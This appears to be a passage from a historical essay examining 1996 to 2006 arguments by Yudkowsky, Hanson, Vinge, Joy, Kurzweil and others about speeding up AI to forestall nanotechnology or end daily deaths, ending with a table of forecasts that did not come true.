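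The two beliefs are compatible if the designers can solve the problem of benevolence before the deadline, and the Institute's confident "yes" suggests that its founders expected to. But they had no more evidence for that schedule than for the date of the AI itself. If the design took longer than nanotechnology, they would have to choose between launching an AI they did not trust and waiting through the period when they expected the world to end. Under the old premise, an early AI was as likely to be good as a late one, so this choice could not have arisen. By the time Yudkowsky disowned what he had written up to 2001, he had come to regard the untrustworthy AI as the greater danger.

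## What the daily death toll was taken to imply

Yudkowsky's plans dealt with people who would die in a future war, while the mortality argument concerns the 150,000 people who were already dying every day, mostly of old age and disease. Drawing a conclusion about AI from that figure requires several more steps, and some of the writers who emphasized the figure most were arguing for better medicine.

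### The figure in Yudkowsky's writing

When Yudkowsky announced *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, he described it as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and he gave no death figure. In a later version of the essay, he wrote that he had had enough of disease, old age, hunger and a planetary death rate of 150,000 a day, and that people could end all of it. This passage may not date from 1996, so he may have called for speed before he began citing the death toll.

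Yudkowsky also cited the number on the Extropian list. When a correspondent brought up how hard to push for the Singularity, Yudkowsky asked if he meant they should push harder because 150,000 people died every day. The correspondent agreed that this was a consideration but said they had to keep it in perspective.

In early 2001, Yudkowsky told the list in *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea* that stopping the "150,000 lives/day planetary death rate" was one of the primary moral drivers behind the Singularity. He said he had held this view since the day he first heard the word. He listed the Singularity's expected date among the opinions he had changed, having moved it from 2025 to 2008.

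Yudkowsky's memory of having always held this view is hard to reconcile with his indifference, in March 1999, to a wait of ten thousand years. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 550 billion people would die during that wait. He also did not mention the daily toll in the opening statement of goals in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he gave only the race with nanotechnology as a reason for speed.

His estimates explain why he put the deadline ahead of the daily death toll. About 55 million people died each year, a little under 1% of the six billion then alive. In 1999 he had given humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. If the other 70% is the risk of extinction over fifteen years, and the risk is the same each year, then the yearly risk is nearly 8%. That is about 460 million expected deaths in the first year, more than eight times the ordinary toll, so anyone who accepted his estimates had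 little need of the daily figure to argue for speed.

### The same deaths as a case for medicine

Robert Freitas, who designed medical nanorobots on paper, gave a detailed count in a November 2002 lecture at a conference of Alcor, an organisation that preserves the bodies of the dead in the hope of reviving them. In the published text, *Death is an Outrage* (2003), Freitas put the deaths of 2001 at nearly 55 million, or about 150,000 a day. United Nations estimates for the start of the century are similar. The UN now estimates about 62 million deaths a year, or 170,000 a day.

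Freitas then excluded deaths from accidents, suicides and wars, which left about 52 million "natural" deaths. He compared this with the Second World War, which he put at 9 million deaths a year. If each life would fill one book, he said, natural death destroys nearly three times the holdings of the Library of Congress every year. When the lecture reached the Extropian list, Hubert Mania called the death figures "tiring and boring" and would have cut them to a few sentences. Robert Bradbury defended them, arguing that some of the audience would not have known the demography.

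Freitas also estimated the monetary value of the lives lost. He combined American estimates of the value of a life at each age with the number of Americans who die at that age, and got an average of about $2 million per death. For 52 million deaths a year, this comes to roughly $100 trillion, more than his estimate of all the tangible wealth in the world. This total applies American values to every country. The lower values for older people also seem inconsistent with the rest of the lecture. Economists use them because older people have fewer years left, but Freitas argued that medicine could restore the old to youth. If he was right, someone who dies at eighty loses centuries of life, just as someone who dies at twenty does.

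Freitas's remedy was nanomedicine. Devices would enter each cell once a year to clear out waste, other treatments would replace damaged chromosomes, and people would keep the bodies of their late teens and live to about 900. He expected the first medical nanorobots in ten or twenty years. American life expectancy was rising by 2.3 years per decade, and a rise of ten years per decade would, on average, put off natural death indefinitely. He thought the rate could quadruple within ten or twenty years, because it had risen fivefold in the 1890s. But the earlier gains came mainly from keeping children alive. By his own figures, the expected age at death of a 70-year-old had risen by only three years since 1850. The history shows that progress can speed up, but it's weak evidence that progress against ageing will speed up in the same way.

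Freitas did not mention AI in the lecture, and his proposal conflicts with Yudkowsky's plan. Anyone who counted daily deaths and believed in nanomedicine had a reason to speed nanotechnology up, but those who accepted the deadline argument wanted AI to come first and so had a reason to hope that nanotechnology would be slow. Yudkowsky had feared that the success of the company Zyvex would lead to grey goo, and Freitas worked there, according to *The Alcor Conference on Extreme Life Extension* (2002), a report by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

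Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist, counted only deaths from ageing, which he put at about 100,000 a day, or two thirds of the total. He too wanted medical research, in his case to repair the damage that builds up in ageing bodies. His essay "The War on Aging" appeared in an anthology by Rose, de Grey and colleagues (2004), which also had chapters on therapeutic cloning and nanomedicine.

Nick Bostrom made the most explicit argument about time. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a dragon eats thousands of people every day, and most of the kingdom accepts this as natural until engineers build a missile that kills it. The king then asks why they started so late, when they could have killed it five or ten years earlier. Bostrom explained that the dragon stands for ageing. He wrote that if a cure takes 25 years instead of 24, more people than live in Canada will die in the extra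 year. His rate of about 70 deaths a minute is roughly 100,000 a day, the same as de Grey's count. The fable is a call for research on ageing, and AI plays no part in it. In his talk *A Philosophical Quest for Our Biggest Problems*, Bostrom used the larger figure of 150,000 for all daily deaths and put death first among humanity's three biggest problems.

Yudkowsky used the daily toll to argue for a superhuman intelligence, while Freitas, de Grey and Bostrom, in his fable, used it to argue for medicine. A banner on the page of Fight Aging!'s *Death is an Outrage* (2002), a notice of the lecture on a site that campaigns for such research, states that the sooner treatments arrive, "the more lives will be saved". The mortality argument makes the same claim about AI. But doctors can try a treatment on a few volunteers and leave everyone else no worse off if it fails, whereas on Yudkowsky's account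 the first superintelligence would decide everybody's future at once.

### How many lives a day is worth

The argument needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the Singularity goes well, *f* the share of deaths that a good Singularity would prevent, *D* the number of deaths per day, and *t* the number of days by which somebody brings it forward. Then:

lives gained = *p* × *f* × *D* × *t*

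If *p* is 0.3, in line with Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of humanity's chances, and *f* is 0.9, then gaining one day saves 0.3 × 0.9 × 150,000 = 40,500 lives. This is still an enormous number, but it is only 27% of the 150,000 that people quoted.

The value of *f* is optimistic. By Freitas's count, accidents, suicide and war cause about 5% of deaths, so eliminating all natural death would give an *f* of about 0.95. If the new intelligence cured only ageing, de Grey's count would put *f* at two thirds, and the gain would fall to 30,000. Choosing any value for *f* also requires a prediction about life after the Singularity, yet in the 1996 announcement Yudkowsky said his essay would explain the "futility of discussing Life After Singularity". If a greater mind's actions can't be foreseen, nobody can know that it will keep people alive.

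The daily death toll, *D*, is easy to misread. AI work done today cannot save the 150,000 people who die today. It can save only people who would otherwise die just before the Singularity, and their number depends on the death rate at that time.

The formula also counts a bad Singularity as costing nothing. Suppose instead that it kills everyone at once. To bring it forward by a day then takes one day from each of six billion people, or about 16 million years of life. With a 70% chance of this outcome, the expected loss is 11.5 million years. The 40,500 people saved in the good case would have to live another 280 years or so on average to make up for it. With Freitas's 900-year lives they easily would, and with ordinary ones they would not. For a pessimist like the Yudkowsky of 1999, then, the mortality argument works only if the Singularity brings very long lives as well as preventing the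 deaths of a particular day. (The sum leaves out any effect of haste on *p* itself. How much safety a year of waiting must buy is a separate calculation, which Bostrom made in a 2026 paper.)

Of the four, a contributor to an AI project can hope to change only *t* directly. Suppose twenty programmers would finish a seed AI in ten years, and that the work divides perfectly. A twenty-first programmer would bring the date forward by about 174 days, saving seven million lives at 40,500 a day. In an industry of ten thousand programmers, one more would bring it forward by about nine hours, saving 15,000 lives. The Institute's change from a worldwide industry to a small private team therefore made each recruit look far more valuable. But if the team's design did not work, or if a rival was going to finish earlier anyway, the recruit would save no lives.

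The same goes for money. Assume, for illustration, that a health charity could save one life for every $5,000. With the $300,000 that Yudkowsky wanted for the early work, it could save sixty. At 40,500 lives a day, the AI project would match this if it made the Singularity arrive a little over two minutes sooner. But if the money had only a one-in-a-million chance of making any difference, success would have to bring the Singularity about four years sooner to match the charity on average. The comparison depends on this probability, and no donor in 2000 could tell a one-in-ten chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

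Yudkowsky did not try to settle such questions by calculation. In July 2001, in a discussion of how to campaign for longer life, he gave a "cast-iron guarantee" that things would be settled by 2030. When somebody asked for numerical arguments, he answered that if the numbers have enough slack to "prove" anything, mathematical projection is the wrong method. This warning is sensible and applies to the mortality argument too. His guarantee also limits what haste could achieve, because if matters were going to be settled by 2030 anyway, no effort could gain more than the years between the earliest possible date and 2030.

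### Whether delay causes the deaths

Causing a day's delay is not necessarily killing, even if 40,500 more people die as a result. Most people think killing is worse than failing to save someone, and a person who never works on AI has at most failed to save people. Yudkowsky's method of navigation doesn't make this distinction, because it ranks actions only by the futures they lead to. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023, where he called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but others stopped that AI from existing.

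Andreessen's charge has some basis when someone actively blocks a rescue, for example by stopping a lifeboat from leaving. But the comparison assumes that the lifeboat endangers nobody else. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may leave another person to die if he has no time to save everyone, but may not run over someone who lies trapped on the road. Building a superintelligence that might kill everyone resembles the second case, at least for those who have not agreed to the risk. The distinction between killing and failing to save therefore weakens the mortality argument and can also become an objection to haste. A strict consequentialist would reject both uses of the distinction and compare the number of lives at stake.

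Another objection is that most of these deaths are no great tragedy, because most of the people who die are old. In *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, Yudkowsky described professional bioethicists as accepting that life is good and death is bad only up to some critical age, after which the rule reverses, and he asked why it should. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks death becomes desirable at eighty-five, but a weaker one to the milder view that death gradually becomes a smaller loss as the years ahead grow fewer and worse. To answer that view, the transhumanist has to add that they are fewer and worse only because of ageing, which the Singularity would cure. The size of the harm then depends on the same optimistic forecast as *f*.

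Some people doubt that such long lives would be worth having, because they would become boring. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky answered that a mind with full control over its own workings could decide what bores it. He argued that boredom comes from noticing that one is acting mechanically, and that such a mind could stop noticing this in its simplest operations and save its attention for things that are still new. This may solve the problem of boredom, but it is unclear how much of the original person would be left after the changes. Yudkowsky had told the list in 2001 that people should "ditch" any parts of being human that turned out to be a bad idea.

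In *Not Very Anti-Death*, the blogger jefftk agreed that a death is bad, because it hurts the people left behind and takes away the dead person's future joy. But if the Earth can support only so many people, a world without death has the same number alive at any time as a world in which new people replace the old. He thought the world without death might be better, since nobody would have to watch friends and family die, but he thought it could also be worse. On this view, the daily toll greatly overstates the loss because it leaves out the people who replace the dead.

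His argument requires that somebody does take their place. Freitas had pointed out that deaths already outnumbered births in many developed countries, and he feared a "Population Implosion" unless death rates fell. Where deaths outnumber births, a longer life need not keep anyone else from being born. Whatever the population figures, a woman who is about to die loses her own life, and the birth of a stranger does not give it back to her. The mortality argument in its usual form leaves out people who do not yet exist, and whether they should count at all is a larger question.

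### Living long enough to see it

Kurzweil concluded that he should try to live until the Singularity, which he expected in about 2045, when he would be 97. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published a book whose subtitle advised readers to live long enough to live forever. Readers were to use existing medicine to stay alive until better medicine arrived, and so on until nanotechnology and AI removed the limit on lifespan. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil took hundreds of supplements a day to live that long.

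Wanting to live until the Singularity is a motive for diet and exercise, but it gives nobody a reason to build AI sooner. Supplements that save a person's life do so whether or not he contributes to the field. One person can have both motives, since someone who fears he will just miss the Singularity would like it to come sooner. But his personal stake is small compared with the daily death toll. Freitas's data imply that an American man of sixty had a little over a one in a hundred chance of dying within the year, so a year's delay would reduce his chance of reaching the Singularity by roughly that much. For a man of fifty, the reduction was about half as large.

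Aaronson also objected that the prospect of eternal life does not remove the need to deal with war, poverty and disease. This objection is relevant to the daily death toll because some of the 150,000 people who die each day are children with infections that doctors already know how to treat. Saving them does not depend on when the Singularity comes or whether it goes well.

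## Objections and replies at the time, 1998 to 2006

Most people who argued with Yudkowsky about how quickly to develop AI also expected machines to surpass human intelligence. Some doubted that nanotechnology had to end in disaster. Others thought that nobody could bring the Singularity forward by much, or worried that an AI built in a hurry would be the greater danger.

Much of the argument survives in the archive of the Extropian list. The best-organised part is a discussion of Vinge's singularity concept, which the economist Robin Hanson set up. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, names the 34 people he invited to comment. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join in on the list. Good, Drexler and Moravec were among the 21 who sent no comment. Hanson had wanted criticism, but it came mainly from people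 who liked the subject enough to write about it unpaid. An archive like this is good evidence that someone had raised an objection by a certain date and of how it was answered, but poor evidence of how many people agreed with the objection. It also leaves out researchers who had never heard of the list or did not think it worth joining.

### Rules and defences for nanotechnology

The deadline argument assumes that nobody can keep nanotechnology under control for long. Critics who denied this were disputing how dangerous nanotechnology was, which they could do without having any opinion about AI.

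Kurzweil's *Promise and Peril* (2000) describes a guideline, proposed by the Foresight Institute, that would ask nanotechnologists not to build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. It also mentions a ban on self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. In a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "broadcast architecture", the machines would have to get their instructions from a secure central server. An escaped machine could make no more copies once the server stopped transmitting to it. Living cells carry their own instructions, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect.

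Kurzweil also expected defences to keep up with the danger, and offered the computer virus as a test case. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Protective software had since kept the damage to less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He expected a much stronger response to anything that could kill. But programmers often improve protective software after a virus has done its damage, and the victims restore their files, whereas nobody could learn or recover after a replicator had consumed the biosphere.

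The Foresight rules work better against accidents than against war, because a government building a weapon has good reason to leave out the central server that a company selling products has good reason to accept. Yudkowsky mainly feared war, so he could have accepted every rule and still wanted AI by 2010.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, questioned the war scenario itself in his comment for Hanson's discussion. People on the list often assumed that the first owner of nanotechnology would have almost unlimited power over everyone else. Sandberg replied that the United States had nuclear weapons first and could not stop other countries from getting them. To dominate the world, an owner would need an unstoppable weapon, a lead long enough to keep rivals from catching up, a way to detect their work, and the will to use the weapon on desperate people who might strike back irrationally.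 Sandberg thought such a lead unlikely because he expected nanotechnology to come out of years of research by competing groups. This is a good answer to the fear of a single conqueror, but Yudkowsky was more afraid of a hundred owners than of one, and Sandberg's competing groups could easily become those owners.

Vinge was less reassuring in his reply to Sandberg. He suspected that people would look back on the 1990s as a short, "blissfully ignorant" period before smaller groups began to use weapons of mass destruction. But he agreed that such destruction would probably do little to slow technical progress.

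Bostrom thought it an open question whether nanotechnology or superintelligence would come first, and expected either one to lead to the other fairly soon. Nanotechnology would supply enough computing power for superintelligence, and the software might then take only a few years. He also thought that several years would pass before nanotechnology made most things, because complex products are hard to design. If so, AI could arrive after nanotechnology and still be in time, provided that weapons were among the products that took longest.

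The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the technology's consequences, accepted the danger but proposed a different remedy. In about 2005 it expected general-purpose molecular manufacturing within ten years, and said that only time would tell whether AI would come first. It feared "nano-anarchy" or "nano-tyranny" if the world was unprepared, and called for a comprehensive plan to manage the technology globally. Someone who shared Yudkowsky's fears could therefore spend the remaining years on international agreements instead of AI. The better choice depended on which would come first, an agreement between governments on a technology that did not yet exist or a superintelligence, and nobody had much evidence about either.

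### Joy's call to give up the research

Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, agreed with Yudkowsky that defences would fail, but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that Drexler's immune system could attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect. He also thought that nobody could build shields against the new technologies in time. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some of the knowledge behind them.

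Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but he expected the newer technologies to let a small group, or even one person, cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years and an intelligent robot was possible by 2030. Yudkowsky saw AI as the way out, whereas Joy counted it among the dangers. Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable without getting close, and he concluded that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. His objection therefore challenges both the safety of AI and the claim that only AI could deal with nanotechnology.

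Joy's main precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. As he explained it, such weapons take an enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them also arms its enemies. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. To extend this approach to technologies with large commercial uses, he wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and scientists who would expose violations even at great personal sacrifice. He admitted that companies would lose some secrecy and everyone some privacy. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme.

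Joy also saw a deadline, which he called the "fail-safe point", the last chance to take control. He thought it was approaching rapidly because the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-copying could come suddenly.

Joy's history of the atomic bomb is a warning to anyone who builds something dangerous in order to be first. The physicists began because Hitler might get the bomb, but they continued after Germany surrendered, and Joy thought the likeliest reason was momentum. An AI project that began as a race against nanotechnology could also continue after its original reason had gone. Joy's reply to the mortality argument was that nobody should pursue near immortality without considering how much doing so adds to the risk of extinction.

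Members of the Extropian list began to react before most of them had read Joy's article. On 13 March 2000 one member quoted another, M. E. Smith, who expected many on the list to disagree with Joy because Joy thought that the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". On 14 March Max More quoted a member named John, who found the article "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was sad to see such an attitude in Silicon Valley. Ken Clements, who had just read the article, wrote the same day that he expected it to be a "watershed event".

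More replied at length in May. In a press release of 18 May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), he stated that giving up these technologies was unethical and would not help humanity survive. In his essay *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called Joy's idea unrealistic and accused Joy of ignorance of earlier thinking about future technologies.

Kurzweil's reply, published on 23 October 2000, conceded more. A conversation with him in a hotel bar in 1998 had started Joy worrying, and he often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible. But he argued that nanotechnology came from a trend towards smaller parts in all of technology, and that many separate projects contributed to it, so nobody could cancel it like a single project. If governments banned the whole field, the work would go underground, and terrorists and other irresponsible people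 would be the only experts. He also asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled new treatments because somebody might one day misuse the same methods. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as Foresight's rule against machines that copy themselves in the wild, together with regulation and computer-assisted surveillance. By his account, he and Joy disagreed only about how much to give up.

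Kurzweil may well have been right that a ban would drive research underground, but even a ban that some groups evaded might delay nanotechnology by years. A hidden group has less money than an open industry and cannot easily buy equipment or compare results. Anyone who believed in the deadline should have welcomed the extra time to develop AI. But Joy wanted to restrict AI as well. If the ban stopped public research on AI but not secret military work on nanotechnology, nanotechnology would arrive before AI, as Yudkowsky feared. To answer Yudkowsky, Joy needed a ban that worked almost everywhere, or one that covered only nanotechnology.

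*MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, a Foresight Institute news item, reports a different reply. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people cannot even tell whether cars have been good or bad for society, so they cannot decide in advance which technologies to forgo. He also denied that faster chips would necessarily become smarter or start to copy themselves. His first point counts equally against the case for rapid development, because people who are this bad at predicting what a technology will do have little reason to trust a prediction that superintelligence will save them.

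### Whether a small group could change the date

Even if nanotechnology was dangerous and unstoppable, hurrying would help only if somebody could make AI arrive sooner. Hanson's criticism is about whether anyone could do this.

Hanson (1998) published *Is a singularity just around the corner?* in June 1998, a few months before the discussion of Vinge. He described two ways the world economy can grow. In the familiar slow way, impatience limits growth, because people save only if the return is high enough to make them wait. In the fast way, investment is so profitable that only the world's total wealth limits it. Going by historical trends, he thought the world might switch to fast growth in about a century and a half. If AI could not arrive before that switch, doubling the pace would still put its arrival in the 2070s, about sixty years after Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology.

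In September, Hanson turned to the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had illustrated it in *Staring into the Singularity* with computers that do their own research. Their speed doubles after two years, then again after one more year, then after another six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which the computers' speed is infinite.

The calculation assumes that each doubling requires as much work as the last. In his comment on Vinge, Hanson argued that improvements usually get harder, because people make the easy ones first. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century and engineers had far better tools than before, yet neither change had made computers improve faster. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last and the researchers are twice as fast, each one still takes two years and there is no explosion.

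The posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continue this argument. On 18 September Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly computers improved. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers the following year would halve the time to the next doubling of computer speed. This objection was a serious problem for *The Plan to Singularity*, which relied on money and extra programmers to speed up AI research.

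Yudkowsky replied the same day that his example was only an illustration. He argued that nobody should expect computers that design their own successors to keep to the human rate of progress, because positive feedback speeds things up enormously. He thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities in five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", or in about ten years with substantially less computing power. He believed the Singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it". This explains why Hanson's statistics did not impress him, since one programmer with the right idea would not show up in them beforehand.

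Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how progress in AI happens. On 11 September Hanson had described Yudkowsky's analysis as based on "a few big wins". Hanson thought the history of AI suggested that progress depended on many small insights, each requiring years of reading and experience. If he was right, a small team could contribute only a small share of them. John Clark, another member, asked what would happen if the rate of discovery became astronomical, and Hanson asked why it would.

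Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, made the case for rapid growth more cautiously. On 7 September he suggested that computers had not yet sped up the economy because their total power was still tiny compared with that of human brains. In a few decades it would be far greater, and the ability to solve problems might grow with it. Hanson answered that even on these assumptions the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That rate, about 41% a year, would make the world 32 times richer in a decade.

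Max More, who had also commented on Vinge, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a mind that thinks very fast still has to wait for experiments, and that it needs money and other people's cooperation before it can change anything. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. This matters for the deadline because a superintelligence would have to prevent a nanowar soon after it was built. If superintelligences were going to be this slow to affect the world, Yudkowsky would need one well before the first nanoweapons. The mortality argument is less vulnerable to this objection, because gradual improvement in medicine would still save people and each day gained would still be worth something.

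Vinge did not claim to know how quickly the change would come. On 16 September he ranked a very sudden transition as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complex software. He had described this possibility in his replies to the commentators as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible performance of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Making a machine a million times as powerful would then improve software performance only twice as much as making it a thousand times as powerful. He did not assert that the law was true, but if it was, no amount of hardware would produce an explosion.

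Hanson gave up on the same day, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and would not defend his opinions about when and how fast. Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that only he was defending the rapid version, and named Moravec and Drexler among its supporters. In *Singularity*, a post of 18 September, Hanson (1998) asked whether all these people meant the same thing and, if so many agreed, why he could not find a coherent analysis that had been through an editor. The archive contains no better evidence than this of how little support the idea of a rapid Singularity had outside this circle, though a lack of publications does not make an idea false.

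### Whether haste makes the AI more dangerous

Some writers in Hanson's discussion questioned whether the AI itself would be safe. In his replies, Vinge wrote that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one. He also imagined two countries with military projects to build a superhuman mind, each convinced that whoever succeeded first would win for good. They spy on each other, the race speeds up, and in the final hours they take very big chances. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

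The deadline argument puts AI researchers in the same position as Vinge's two countries. Each country expects a catastrophe if it comes second, so any precaution that takes time looks like a mistake. In Yudkowsky's argument, the rival was a technology rather than another AI project, but the builders would face much the same pressure.

Vinge preferred a slow transition. He did not explain why, but presumably it would give people more time to notice their mistakes. Yudkowsky thought a quick transition was safer because a slow one would give people more time to kill one another. In his comment on Vinge, he described an early stage, possibly lasting a generation, in which minds slightly beyond the human level would disrupt society and nanowar would be a constant threat. He thought an AI that improved itself rapidly would let humanity skip this stage.

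In a post of 7 September, Yudkowsky argued that some generation would eventually have to choose between Singularity and extinction, and asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?" One answer is that a later generation might know how to build a safer machine. But in his comment on Vinge, he held that programmers should never impose arbitrary goals on an AI. Its goals should rest on logic alone, so that if its reasoning went wrong, the goals would collapse and the AI would do nothing. A builder who believed this would see no need for a long safety project before building the AI.

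Bostrom, in the same discussion, rejected the view of intelligence behind this. He thought a superintelligence would keep the basic values its makers gave it rather than adopt worthier ones merely because it was clever. It could well turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine. He allowed that its makers might give it the wrong values through a serious mistake. Bostrom drew no conclusion about speed from this, but people in a hurry make more mistakes, and on his account the machine would have no reason to correct a mistake in its values.

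Vinge admitted that Yudkowsky's comment had moved him, and said that he should therefore judge it carefully. Yudkowsky had called the Singularity both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge observed that many successful ideologies had made both claims, whether or not they were true, but added that sometimes they are.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, raised later objections. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his own writings, includes a May 2003 critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI and a December 2005 critique of its theory of "collective volition". In June 2006 he replied to an article by Yudkowsky on the risks of AI. By then both men were writing about AI as a danger, which Yudkowsky had hardly done in 1998.

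Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI but not ban it, and in May 2006 he complained that no speaker at that year's Singularity Summit would argue for this. The previous November, he had written that the public must learn about the technology and exercise "collective, democratic control" over it. Yudkowsky's plan in 2000 had been to resist regulation. Educating the public and passing laws take years, so anyone who expected nanowar by 2015 would have doubted that there was time. Hibbard's programme was practical only if the danger from nanotechnology was further off than Yudkowsky thought, or if an AI built without public control would be even worse than that danger.

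## The predicted dates and what happened

The danger from nanotechnology was further off than Yudkowsky thought. By October 2026 nobody had built a molecular assembler or fought a war with weapons made by one. Nobody had built the seed AI he planned, either. The table gives the main dated forecasts. The 2021 and 2029 dates and Bostrom's 1997 forecast come from AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*.

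| Author and year | Event | Predicted date | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence | By 2023; a surprise before 2005 or after 2030 | Not by 2023; the range is still open |
| Drexler, quoted in *Wired*, 1995 | Molecular nanotechnology | 2015 | Did not arrive |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Did not happen |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Superintelligence | Plausibly by about 2033 | Open |
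| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanowar | 2003 at the earliest, expected before 2015 | Did not happen |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Seed AI that surpasses humans | 2006 at best, 2020 more realistically | Did not arrive |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Molecular nanotechnology | Even chance by 2010 or sooner | Did not arrive |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | Its own AI surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Did not arrive |
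| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, about 2005 | General-purpose molecular manufacturing | Within ten years | Did not arrive |

Boys Who Cried AI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a page in an archive of failed predictions, gives 2010 as the arrival date in the Institute's forecast. This is a little unfair, since the stated range ran to 2020, but that year has passed too. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it at both ends until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely. His target of 2005 is harder to judge, because he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting it only with funding of a hundred million dollars a year, which he never received.

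Vinge's range has four years left, but some of the hardware reasoning behind it has already been tested. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from science-fiction writer Damien Broderick's book, links the range to optimists' suspicion that computers only a hundred or a thousand times better than those of the time could imitate human complexity. If performance doubles every two years, a hundredfold gain takes about 13 years and a thousandfold gain about 20, so the machines would have been ready between 2006 and 2013. Computers did improve by that much, yet no program of 2013 came close to human intelligence. Either the brain does more computing than the optimists assumed, or programmers still lacked the right ideas.

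### Why nobody built an assembler

Yudkowsky had started from Drexler's date of 2015. Drexler had given *Wired* the same date in 1993, in a forecast that Elon University reproduces in its collection of old predictions. He wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would be the size of molecules and a million supercomputers would fit in a pocket. In fact, a good phone of 2015 had roughly the computing power of one leading supercomputer of 1993. The larger problem is that chips can go on shrinking for decades without anyone attempting to build a machine that places atoms and copies itself, so the trend is weak evidence of when somebody will build one.

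Some chemists thought molecular assemblers were impossible. The most prominent was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he raised two objections. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that an assembler would have to hold all the atoms around a reaction site at once to control the reaction, but its arms, made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to fit. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it and could not be released.

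Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler said that assemblers would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, much as ribosomes do when they build proteins, and would not have the fingers Smalley had described. Smalley replied that such chemistry needs something like an enzyme, and that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, by mechanical positioning alone. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would not usually produce the desired reaction.

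Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler had not proposed. But ribosomes show only that molecular machines can build proteins, and Drexler wanted machines that could build almost anything. Neither man could cite an experiment that settled the matter. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could make, how fast, or with how many errors, and recommended experiments.

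Few people had the money to do them. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate, gave the keynote at Foresight's conference in November 1998, and MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) called the conference a raging success. The same article raised the possibility that the new science would leave Drexler behind, and it largely did. The United States put billions of dollars into its National Nanotechnology Initiative, but by then "nanotechnology" covered a broad range of chemistry and materials research, as JohnFaith complained in *Wired article on Drexler* on Foresight's website. The Foresight Institute attributes Smalley's hostility partly to his fear that Joy's article in *Wired* would scare the government out of funding the field. That account comes from Drexler's side, but Smalley did say publicly that talk of runaway machines was scaring people.

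According to another Foresight Institute essay, written about twenty years after the institute's first conference in 1989, funding attracted people who cared more about the money than about the original vision, and most of them worked on near-term applications. So the large investments that had persuaded Yudkowsky to bring his date forward were poor evidence of how soon assemblers would arrive, because a government could spend a billion dollars on nanotechnology in the new sense without bringing Drexler's kind much closer.

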